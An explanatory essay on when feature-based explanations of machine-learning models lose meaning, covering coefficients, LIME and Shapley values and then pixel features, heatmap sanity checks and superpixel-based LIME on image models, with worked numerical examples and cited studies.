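# When feature-based explanations lose meaning: pixels, PCA components and t-SNE embeddings as inputs to interpretable models

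## What does an explanation built from features take for granted?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases and that turns the recorded facts of a new case into a prediction. Each recorded fact is a *feature*: one input variable of the model, such as a person's age or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. A feature-based explanation accounts for a model, or for a single prediction, by stating how much each feature counted or which feature values decided the outcome. This is still the usual kind of explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes the most common methods as those that give every input feature an importance score. (Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use the word "feature" for internal parts of a model, among them single neurons and directions in its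 activations, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets out. That usage is a separate matter.)

An explanation built from features helps a person only if the features mean something to that person, as age and income do. Many models, though, use inputs that people have no everyday words for. These include single pixels, principal components (the weighted sums of many measurements that principal component analysis, or PCA, produces), and the coordinates that t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated datasets as flat maps, gives to each data point. A reader can learn almost nothing from a model built on such inputs, even when the model is very short.

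### Two models that a person can read

Imagine a lender that scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 500 + 2 × age + 1.5 × income − 40 × late payments

Age is in years, income is in thousands of dollars a year, and the late payments are those of the past two years. This is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's *coefficient*, and adds up the results. Anyone can check it by hand. One late payment lowers the score by 40 points, as much as 20 years of age raise it. Real credit scoring is fairly similar. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of this kind into a probability, and that FICO gives interpretability as a reason. FICO's features include debt ratio, the average age of accounts and the number of late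 payments.

A decision tree for the same applicants could consist of two *splits*, where a split is a test that compares one feature with a threshold. The first split refuses applicants with more than two late payments. The second refuses any remaining applicants with an income below 30,000 dollars and approves the rest. The tree does not use age. The explanation for a decision is the path that the applicant took through the tree.

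An applicant who is 30 years old, earns 60,000 dollars and has three late payments gets a score of 530 from the formula. The tree rejects the loan, and the whole explanation is "more than two late payments".

### How LIME and Shapley values produce attributions

Nobody can read a model with millions of coefficients this way, so explanation methods calculate *attributions*. An attribution is the number a method assigns to one feature for one prediction. Two methods come up often.

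Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box and approximates it near one case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a small linear model, called a *surrogate*, by minimising the weighted squared difference between the two models' outputs, with a cap on the number of nonzero coefficients. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. Its inputs need not be the original model's features, which matters a good deal for images. Around the refused applicant, the tree approves copies with two late payments and refuses copies with three, while changing income by a few thousand dollars makes no difference. A surrogate for the tree would therefore put its weight on late payments and almost none on income. If the copies ranged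 widely enough to include incomes below 30,000, income would get some weight too.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP on them. One starts from the average prediction over all applicants, as if nothing were known about this one, then reveals the features one at a time and notes how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on what came before, the Shapley value averages a feature's steps over all possible orders. With M features, and v(S) for the expected prediction once the features in the set S are known, the attribution of feature i is

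φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The fraction is just the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The tree shows why the order in which we reveal features matters. Suppose that one applicant in five has more than two late payments, that one in four earns less than 30,000 dollars, and that late payments, income and age are independent of each other. The tree then approves 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of applicants. If we reveal this applicant's three late payments first, the chance of approval falls from 60% to zero, and income adds nothing. If we reveal income first, the chance rises to 80% before the late payments take it to zero. Averaging over the orders gives −70 percentage points for late payments, +10 for income and zero for age. Income gets credit although the applicant's path through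 the tree never reaches the income split. Both accounts are correct, because the path describes how the tree reached its decision, whereas the Shapley values compare this applicant with the average one.

For a linear model with independent features the orders stop mattering. Revealing a feature replaces its average by its actual value, which moves the prediction by the coefficient times the difference, whatever one already knows. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes this out for two features, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it for any number:

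φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where βᵢ is the coefficient and xᵢ the value for this case. If the average applicant is 40, earns 50,000 dollars and has one late payment, the attributions for the credit score are these:

| Feature | Average | This applicant | Coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 40 | 30 | +2 | −20 |
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 50 | 60 | +1.5 | +15 |
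| Late payments | 1 | 3 | −40 | −80 |

The average score is 615, and 615 − 20 + 15 − 80 gives the applicant's 530. (Lundberg and Lee's own corollary for linear models prints the intercept, here 500, as the starting value. The sum only comes out right from the average prediction.)

Age has a positive coefficient but a negative attribution because the applicant is younger than average. Other conventions give different numbers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) mentions coefficient times value as one way of reading contributions off a surrogate, and by that rule age contributes +60. This rule compares the applicant with one aged zero, which is an unrealistic baseline for a loan.

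### The assumption about the inputs

The arithmetic would still work if the features were renamed V1, V2 and V3. A person could still work through the formula's three terms by hand, a property Lipton calls *simulatability*. But the formula would lose what he calls *decomposability*, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Because the inputs must be "individually interpretable", Lipton notes, decomposability rules out some models with highly engineered or anonymous features. A linear model can therefore lack decomposability even if it has few terms.

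Samek and colleagues state the same requirement for attribution methods. They write that anyone who uses these methods makes the "implicit assumption" that the receiver can interpret the input features. In their example, a small neural network predicts that a batch of concrete will have low compressive strength. According to the attributions, too little cement and too short an age lowered the prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset this. Everyone knows what cement is, but blast furnace slag may mean something only to a specialist. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) also write in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are "only as interpretable as their features".

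Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, think that the assumption typically holds only for low-dimensional data, meaning data with few variables per case, and not for images or texts. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction between tables in which every column is meaningful and "raw" data in which a single pixel or word is of no use alone. Lipton, by contrast, argues that deep networks work on raw or lightly processed features, so at least their features are "intuitively meaningful", while linear models often need heavy feature engineering to perform as well. He has a point about the engineering, but it is much less clear that raw inputs are intuitively meaningful, and pixels are the obvious case to check.

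Lipton also warns against relying too heavily on features that have clear names. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. This is probably because vaccination can act as a proxy for frailty. If frail people get vaccinated more often and the model has no other indicator of frailty, vaccination will appear to go with more flu. Adding the missing indicators can turn the coefficient negative, even though "vaccination" means the same thing in both models.

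The statistician Hoaglin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, explains that the other features in a model are part of the definition of each coefficient. For example, 2x + 5t equals −3x + 5(t + x), so replacing the feature t with t + x changes the coefficient of x from 2 to −3 without changing any predictions. His example with real data uses 22 foreign cars from a 1978 dataset. When weight is the only feature, an extra 1,000 pounds is associated with about 2.2 more gallons of fuel per 100 miles. When engine displacement is added to the model, the figure for weight drops to 0.4 and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

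### Three conditions for a readable feature

A person who sees "−40" beside "late payments" takes this to mean that one more late payment, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score by 40 points. That statement is informative only if the feature meets three conditions. These conditions are a working test suggested by the statement's wording, not an established definition.

A feature-based explanation assumes that each feature refers to the same thing in every case. Suppose the lender's table also has a column for the balance of "loan 2", with loans numbered in whatever order the applicant listed them. Loan 2 may be a mortgage for one person and a phone contract for the next. The column has a name, a unit and a coefficient, but the coefficient doesn't describe the effect of any one kind of loan. Attributions for a single applicant have the same problem, because they measure a distance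 from the average, and an average over mortgages and phone contracts is hard to interpret.

*The reader can judge its scale.* "One more unit" is informative if the reader knows whether a unit is a lot. The lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors* give the example of a model with one feature in miles and another in volts, where the larger coefficient need not belong to the stronger relationship. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands shrinks its coefficient from 1.5 to 0.0015 but leaves every score the same. The attribution of +15 also stays the same because the unit cancels out, but the reader still has to judge whether 60,000 is far above an average of 50,000. The condition applies to trees too, since a borrower can object that a limit of two late payments is too strict but has no basis for objecting to a limit of 0.37 on an unfamiliar scale.

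*It makes sense to imagine the feature changing alone.* The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, gives the standard reading of a coefficient, which holds all other features constant. Hoaglin wants people to abandon that reading. In a model that contains both x and x², nobody can change one without changing the other, except by switching x to −x. In his car data, cars with the same engine displacement have only a narrow range of weights. He accepts that the coefficient indicates how the predicted value would change if one could raise a single feature and leave the others unchanged. The sentence about late payments is therefore safe as a description of the lender's formula, but applying it to borrowers requires borrowers who differ in late payments and in little else. For many pairs of features, it is rare to find people who differ in one but hardly at all in the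 other.

A feature's coefficient can be readable even if nobody can act on the feature. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends telling a bank customer about the number of active loans rather than about age, because the customer can pay off a loan but cannot change their age. That is sound advice for a bank, but the coefficient for age is still readable because it is easy to imagine two applicants who are alike except for ten years of age. Conversely, a feature that is easy to change on its own may be a poor guide to anything else. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which does nothing for their ability to repay.

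A feature can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and how well it does depends on the reader. For example, the amount of slag in a batch of concrete may meet all three conditions for an engineer but not the condition on scale for the person buying the house.

### Faithful to the model, meaningful to the reader

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) distinguish whether a person can understand an explanation from whether it is true of the model. They call a description interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses "a vocabulary that is meaningful to the user", and complete if it accurately describes how the system operates. A printout of every parameter and operation in a neural network would be perfectly complete but useless to nearly everyone. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise treat interpretability and *local fidelity*, agreement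 with the model near the case in question, as separate requirements.

In the credit example, "V3 contributed −80" describes the model exactly but means nothing to the applicant, whereas "We refused you because of your low income" is easy to understand but false. The false explanation is probably more dangerous, since people tend to accept explanations that sound sensible, and Lipton warns that methods tuned to satisfy people may produce plausible stories.

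Much of the technical argument over attribution concerns faithfulness. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference case or the meaning of a feature's "absence". They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Solving this serious problem would not help the applicant who gets a number for V3, because faithfulness checks compare an explanation with the model's behaviour and give the same result whether or not the columns have names.

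The two questions are connected when features are dependent. The simple formula for the linear case assumed independent features. Sarpong and Commey point out that without independence, two versions of Shapley values no longer agree. One version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it can pair a 20-year-old with the income of a senior surgeon. The other fills them in as they usually occur alongside the known ones. This avoids unrealistic applicants, but it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Even with a coefficient of zero, age would still receive an attribution, because knowing someone's age changes the income one expects. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two versions on linear models. The first was better for working out how to change a model's prediction. The second recovered more of the truly relevant features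 from biological data when the model itself used only a few of them. A reader who sees "age: −20" cannot tell which version produced it.

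## Why does a single pixel say so little?

Lipton's view that raw inputs are at least intuitively meaningful is easy to check on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It contains 70,000 grey images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a model that uses the raw data has 784 features. Each feature is the brightness of one pixel, a whole number from 0 for the black background to 255 for the whitest ink. If we number the pixels row by row from the top left, pixel 378 is the 14th pixel of the 14th row, right beside the centre.

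### A tree with named features and a tree with pixels

For *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, an overview in The Gradient, Owen Shen compared decision trees trained on easily named image features with one trained on raw pixels. He used five named features: the image's average brightness, the average brightness of the outline found by an edge detector, the number of corners in that outline, the width and the height. With these features, a tree of depth 3, which applies at most three splits to each image, classified 33% of the training images correctly. Increasing the depth to ten raised this only to around 50%. A depth-3 tree trained on the 784 raw grey values classified 50% of both the training and test images correctly.

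Random guessing would be about 10% accurate. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight endpoints for ten digits, so it misclassifies every example of at least two digits and cannot do much better than 80%. It has at most seven splits, while a tree of depth 10 can have 1,023. The tree with seven splits on pixels did about as well as a far larger tree built on named features.

The small tree with named features is easy to follow. At the top, it predicts a 1 if the width is below 7.5 pixels, which makes sense because 1 is the thinnest digit. Near the bottom, it separates 4s from 7s by the number of corners, and 4s do have more corners. A reader can also challenge its rules, for instance by pointing out that some people write a 1 with a long foot.

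To take an invented example, a split in the pixel tree might be "pixel 378 is brighter than 120". Shen writes that it isn't clear why the tree splits on the pixels it does. The usual training algorithm tries every feature with every threshold and keeps the pair that best separates the digits, so pixel 378 would be in the tree because it scored higher than the other 783. Its neighbour, pixel 379, holds nearly the same values and probably scored almost as well, so a slightly different set of training images might have put it there instead. From this the reader learns how the pixel was chosen, but nothing about digits. The reader can guess afterwards that ink near the centre counts against a 0, but guessing gets harder further down the tree, where each split applies only to the images that came through the splits above it.

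Shen's pixel tree explains very little, even though it fits the usual argument for trees. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) gives that argument, which is that a tree's classification is easy to explain because it rests on a fairly short sequence of decisions, each based directly on the input data. Shen's tree makes three decisions per image, all directly on the raw data.

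This was one small, informal experiment, and its outcome depends on the five features, which Shen calls very crude. Adding the number of closed loops (two in an 8, one in a 0, 6 or 9, usually none in a 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7) would probably have helped the first tree a lot. Shen also reports no test accuracy for that tree. The comparison gives a case in which the less readable inputs were more useful to the model, but it doesn't establish that features with names must do worse than pixels.

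Both trees also classify digits very poorly. The tutorial *Classification and regression trees* trains a tree of unlimited depth on the raw pixels, and the tree classifies every training image correctly but only 87.35% of the test images. According to *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (2020), several standard methods easily reach 97% to 98%, and convolutional networks, which scan an image for small local patterns, exceed 99%. In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a convolutional network with a 1998 design reaches 99.1% with ordinary training. The best combinations of networks listed in *MNIST-NET10* (2020) misclassify between 13 and 21 of the 10,000 test digits. The pixels therefore contain almost everything a model needs to recognise a digit, and the difficulty is in how a human reader interprets them.

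### What a pixel refers to

A pixel feature records the brightness at one fixed position in the image. A 1 might be drawn as a vertical bar, 3 pixels wide and 20 high, that covers pixels 13 to 15 of each row it crosses. Pixel 378 lies inside the bar and has the value 255. If the bar moves two pixels to the right, pixel 378 drops to 0, and any split on it sends the image down the other branch. The move switches 80 of the 784 features between black and white, although the digit is the same. Its width, height and number of corners do not change, and neither does the average brightness of the image.

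Pixel 378, like the lender's "loan 2" column, represents different things in different examples. It holds part of a stroke in one image and the hole of a 0 in another, so its coefficient can describe only the effect of brightness at that spot, not the effect of a stroke or a hole.

The problem is worse in photographs. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) point out in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* that all the pixels change when the camera moves. They also show a portrait next to three altered copies: one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. The pixel-by-pixel differences from the original add up to the same total for each copy, though a viewer would barely notice the shift.

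### What its brightness means

A pixel's value is easy to read, since 230 is bright and 20 is dark, but the significance of a bright pixel depends on the pixels around it. If the pixels on all sides are also bright, it is inside a thick stroke. If the pixels to its left and right are dark, it belongs to a thin vertical line, and if all the surrounding pixels are dark, it is probably a speck of dirt. A linear model multiplies the pixel's brightness by the same coefficient in all of these cases.

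Li and colleagues work through a toy image of four pixels, with brightness values of 56 and 231 in the top row and 24 and 2 in the bottom row. The score for "cat" is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

Anyone can check this sum, so the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense. The top right pixel contributed −115.5, which almost determined the result on its own. But we can't tell from the formula why brightness there should be evidence against a cat, and a real photograph would have thousands of such terms.

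A pixel's attribution can also depend on which shade is stored as 0. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, warn that explanations in raw pixels are often noisy and may change when a constant is added to the inputs. Suppose, for example, that someone inverts MNIST to show black ink on white paper, so that 0 becomes 255 and 255 becomes 0, then flips the sign of every coefficient and adjusts the intercept to match. The predictions stay the same. But if an attribution is the coefficient times the pixel value, a pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of zero, so only the ink can receive credit or blame in the original version and only the background in the inverted one.

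Shapley values for a linear model avoid this because they measure from the average, so the inversion cancels out. But the reader then has to interpret a different baseline, the average brightness of pixel 378 over all ten digits, which is a shade of grey that isn't typical of any particular digit.

### Changing one pixel and nothing else

Hardly anything that happens to a handwritten digit changes just one pixel, whereas two loan applicants can differ by little more than one late payment. A thicker pen, a longer stroke or a different slant changes dozens of pixels together, and a change of lighting alters nearly every pixel of a photograph. Exceptions such as a dead spot on the camera's sensor or a grain of dust on the scanner don't interest someone who wants to know why the model mistook a 4 for a 9.

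The statement "one more unit of brightness at pixel 378 adds 0.02 to the score for 3" can correctly describe a model, but it doesn't answer a question anyone would have about a digit. Attribution methods that fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones have the same problem on a larger scale, because with pixels they produce patchworks of several digits that no one would write.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that people rarely use pixels as the basic units for understanding an image, and instead rely on strokes and other larger features.

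### Shuffling the pixels

A thought experiment shows how what the model uses differs from what the reader uses. We could pick one random rearrangement of the 784 pixel positions and apply it to every MNIST image, so that pixel 1 always moves to position 502, say, and pixel 2 to position 37. Every image would then look like static to a person.

For a linear model nothing of importance has changed. Its score for a digit is

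score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ is its coefficient and b is the intercept. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. If pixel i moves to a new position and its coefficient moves along with it, every image keeps its old score. Each model for the original images therefore has a twin for the shuffled ones with exactly the same errors, and a training method that treats all features alike will do equally well on both. The same goes for a decision tree. At each split the algorithm searches through all the features for the best one, and the order of the search can matter only if two features tie.

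Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, carried out the shuffle on three datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). He did not test linear models or trees. One of his two networks, however, was a plain network in which every unit of the first layer receives all the pixels, so that it is equally indifferent to their order. The other was a convolutional network, whose units each cover a patch of 3 by 3 neighbouring pixels. The best test accuracies were these:

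| Dataset | Plain network, original | Plain network, shuffled | Convolutional network, original | Convolutional network, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

After the shuffle, the plain network lost at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The convolutional network lost its whole advantage over the plain network, and on CIFAR-10 it lost more than 30 points, because shuffling scatters the local patterns it depends on. It still scored far above chance. Its most frequent mistake on the original photographs was mistaking a cat for a dog, and it still confused cats and dogs more than any other pair after the shuffle, although a person could not have recognized either animal in the shuffled images.

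People can apparently recognise objects even after a lot of pixel shuffling, as long as some of the original arrangement remains. In *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022), people still recognised every object when the experimenters shuffled pixels with a probability of one half. Three neural networks trained on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, got only 35% to 38% right at that setting. *Key-Nets* (2020), which proposes cameras that protect privacy by scrambling what they record, reports that images remained very recognisable after light shuffling but not after heavy shuffling.

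A reader finds the meaning of an image in the arrangement of its pixels, which linear models and trees don't use. Shuffling the columns of a loan table does no harm because each column keeps its name, but a pixel is identified only by its position. If the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, a list of the ten most important pixels would be the same apart from the numbering, and a reader would learn about as much from it as from the original list.

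### Weights redrawn as an image

Shen's essay also contains a good reply, which is that pixel weights can be informative when viewed together. He trained a linear classifier on MNIST and printed some of its weights (coefficients), a run of zeros interrupted by numbers such as −0.038 and −0.081. It is hard to learn anything from that list. But when he arranged the weights for the digit 0 in the images' original 28-by-28 grid and coloured them by value, the positive weights formed a rough ring around a blank centre. The weights for the digit 3 showed the curves of a 3.

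These pictures are a real explanation. They suggest that the model favours a 0 when there is ink along the ring and little in the middle, which is a sensible way to recognise a 0. But they work because the person who draws them puts back the arrangement that the model ignored. For a model trained on shuffled digits, the same procedure would give static until somebody undid the shuffle. Nor does any single weight become readable. If one covered the whole picture except for pixel 378, the reader would be left with a coloured square. Lipton's remark about raw inputs thus seems right for whole images and wrong for the 784 features taken one at a time. (Heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its attribution for one prediction, depend on the same redrawing.)

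The pictures are so clear because the makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the frame. The upper curve of a 3 therefore falls in roughly the same area every time, and pixels in that area refer to something fairly constant. Under these conditions the weights act as a template. An image gets a high score for 3 if its ink falls where the weights are positive and not where they are negative.

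The template works better when the images are better aligned. In early tests on MNIST, a linear classifier misread 12% of the digits, but only 8.4% when the slanted ones were straightened first. Nearest-neighbour methods are among those that easily reach 97% to 98% accuracy on MNIST, even though Li and colleagues state that nobody classifies images by finding the training image with the smallest pixel-by-pixel distance, since such distances are uninformative. Alignment may explain this discrepancy, because pixel-by-pixel distances are informative when the same pixel tends to show the same part of the object.

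In CIFAR-10, as Ivan notes, the objects are not centred and the backgrounds vary. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a set of notes on the Stanford course, describes the templates that a linear classifier learns from these images. The horse template seems to show a horse with two heads, because some horses face left and others face right, and the model has only one set of weights for both. The car template merges cars seen from all sides and is red, probably because red is the most common car colour in the dataset.

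A reader can still learn something about the data from such a picture. But the classifier would never find a two-headed horse in a photograph, and even that shape is probably visible only because many of the horses take up a similar part of the frame. If an object were equally likely to appear anywhere, no pixel would be more likely than another to show its head or its legs, and the best template would be a single average colour. Drawing the weights as an image would then reveal nothing about the object's shape, although each photograph would be as easy to recognise as before.

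### Images in which a position has a name

Pixels are therefore better features when the subject is aligned the same way in every image. According to lecture slides from the University of Chicago, template matching works well for faces, but other objects, such as people and cars, need templates that can deform. In upright, closely cropped portraits, the eyes and mouth are always in about the same places, so "the pixels around the left eye" refers to roughly the same pixels throughout the dataset.

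A pixel can mean more in a satellite image, because once software has matched each image in a series to a map, the pixel stands for the same patch of ground, perhaps ten metres across, in every image. People can identify that patch by an address or as the corner of a field. It can also change more or less independently of the ground around it, for example when someone puts up a building there. A model that predicts flood damage from such pixels could have coefficients that a local resident would understand. Similarly, in images from a fixed camera above a car park, a small group of pixels always shows the same parking space.

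Medical images fall in between. Researchers often warp brain scans to fit a standard brain, so that a given position lies in roughly the same anatomical structure for every patient, and an anatomist can name that structure. In CT scans, brightness is also meaningful because it follows a fixed scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Most conventional MRI scans have no such scale, so the same tissue can look brighter on one machine than on another. The alignment to the standard brain is also approximate, particularly for patients with unusual anatomy, who may be the ones a doctor wants to ask about.

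Knowing a pixel's position also helps little if the relevant sign is not tied to a position. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention that doctors looking for tumours consider whether the tissue is rugged, irregular or elongated. A tumour can have these properties anywhere in an organ, and it takes many pixels to show any of them.

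## Does grouping pixels into regions or concepts restore meaning?

People recognise a digit by its strokes and a bird by its wings, so it seems natural to explain an image model in units larger than a pixel. With a heatmap, viewers group the pixels themselves. Superpixel methods use an algorithm to divide the image into patches. The most ambitious approach builds the model itself on concepts such as "black wings", so its features have names from the start.

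### Heatmaps show where, not what

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 attributions. Viewers of a heatmap, also called a saliency map, don't need to read them one by one, because they see neighbouring coloured pixels as a patch and recognise the part of the photograph underneath.

Suppose a model classifies an image as a 9 and the heatmap is bright over the loop. The reader learns that the loop's pixels mattered, but the model may have responded to the loop being closed, its roundness, its height in the frame or the thickness of the ink. The heatmap could look the same in all four cases, so the reader has to guess the property and will probably choose one that seems sensible.

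This makes it risky to judge heatmaps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares heatmaps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes between light and dark. The edge detector uses neither the model nor its training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though an untrained network would have produced much the same picture.

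They then ran two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, both changes should alter it a great deal.

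The plain gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, gave almost the same heatmap even after every weight was random, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values had mixed results. The signs of their attributions were soon unrelated to the original ones, but the bird remained visible because multiplying by the pixel values reproduces the image's shapes in the heatmap.

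Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why the gradients of an untrained network can outline edges. In a network with one layer of 3-by-3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. The same units are active throughout an evenly coloured area, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges, where the pattern of active units changes.

Later researchers have adopted the tests. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both and repeats the verdict on the guided methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to its own image classifier, whose heatmaps changed a lot when the weights were randomized. Passing the test shows that the heatmap depends on the network, but not that the reader has guessed the right property.

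Heatmaps can also differ between two networks trained on the same task with different images or different random starting weights. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) reduced these differences by giving all the pixels in a superpixel (a connected patch of similar pixels) the same value. Some of the improvement probably comes from averaging alone, which would smooth out noise even if the patches meant nothing.

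### Switching superpixels on and off

LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around one case, uses superpixels differently, as inputs to the surrogate, while the network still receives pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues call the surrogate's input an *interpretable representation*, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per superpixel, where 1 means the patch is visible and 0 means it is covered.

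Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, go through the procedure for a photograph of a dog in the snow, which a network called Inception v3 classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. A segmentation algorithm cut the photograph into 11 superpixels, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to show some and hide the others. LIME draws a random sample of these combinations, paints over the hidden patches in each and runs the network on the resulting images. It then fits

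probability of "Eskimo dog" ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₁z₁₁

where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if not. Superpixel 3 received the largest coefficient, 0.409, and superpixel 7 came next with 0.326. According to the surrogate, then, uncovering superpixel 3 adds about 41 percentage points to the probability.

A coefficient for a superpixel is much easier to read than one for pixel 378. The feature has only two values, and the reader can look at the patch and name what it shows. But superpixel 3 in the next photograph may be a piece of sky, so the label has no meaning outside this image. Superpixels therefore suit explanations of single predictions but could not serve as the features of a model for all images.

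Some predictions also depend on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of particular patches can't explain that prediction, because the tone is the same in all of them.

Adding up the superpixels' contributions can also mislead. When Sokol and Flach hid everything except superpixel 3, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. Also uncovering superpixel 7 raised this to only 81%, although its coefficient suggests a gain of about 33 points. The two superpixels are neighbours and may supply much the same evidence, and a sum of separate contributions cannot represent that overlap.

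### What covers a hidden patch

The network's confidence also stayed suspiciously high with ten of the eleven patches hidden. LIME had filled each hidden patch with its average colour, which left the borders between patches and a rough version of the scene visible. When Sokol and Flach used black instead, the probability of "Eskimo dog" fell to 9%, and "Siberian husky" became the top prediction at 59%.

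The explanation also changed. With the same network, photograph and sample of combinations but black paint, superpixel 3 got 0.299 and superpixel 7 got 0.332, so the two most important superpixels swapped places.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that the snow in the background was important for this picture. Sokol and Flach question whether LIME can establish that, because a snowy patch filled with its average colour is off-white and still looks like snow. A coefficient near zero could mean either that the network ignores snow or that the snow was never effectively removed.

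In a larger test, Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, compared eight ways of covering pieces of an image, using 100 photographs each cut into 5 to 40 pieces. They hid more and more pieces and measured how much the probability of the original class changed. Filling each piece with its average colour had the least effect, and the gap between it and the other methods widened as the pieces got smaller, because a small piece is nearly uniform already. Six fixed colours, from black to pink, and a random colour for each piece all worked about equally well. They conclude that LIME-style explanations should avoid the average colour.

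A fixed colour is still not neutral. A black patch may count as evidence for a class of black objects, and a photograph with large black patches is unlike anything in the network's training data. Text is easier to handle because one can delete a word from a sentence, whereas most image models need a value for every pixel.

### Where the cuts fall

The choice of patches can matter even more than the paint used to hide them. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a network that sorts scanned documents into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. They ran LIME repeatedly on invoices, budgets and forms, each time with a new random sample of hidden patches. They then compared the patch rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means that every run gave the same order. They also used R² to measure how well the linear surrogate fitted the network's outputs,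 where 1 is a perfect fit.

| How they cut up the page | Agreement between runs | Fit of the surrogate (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels (Quickshift) | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Superpixels (SLIC) | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around the text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain grid, 4 by 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes plus a 30-by-10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results partly to patches that match the structure of a document. That is plausible for the text boxes, but the plain grid, which can cut through a word, gave the most stable explanations. A 16-cell grid has only 16 coefficients to estimate, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the explanations less stable than those from SLIC. Agreement between runs therefore seems to depend largely on the number of patches, so it is weak evidence that the patches are meaningful.

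A known flaw in the dataset provides better evidence for the text boxes. Many of the documents carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks rely on these codes and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. In a sample of 60 documents, the explanations based on text boxes ranked the code first in 15. In those 15, the SLIC explanations ranked it among the top five only five times. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39 because the superpixels had merged the small code with the blank paper around it.

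Telnoff and colleagues selected these 15 documents based on the text-box result and don't report how many codes SLIC found that the boxes missed, so the comparison favours the boxes. Still, someone who read only the superpixel explanations could easily have missed a real shortcut. Anyone who has handled invoices would recognise a faint line of digits as a separate unit, but an algorithm that groups pixels by colour cannot.

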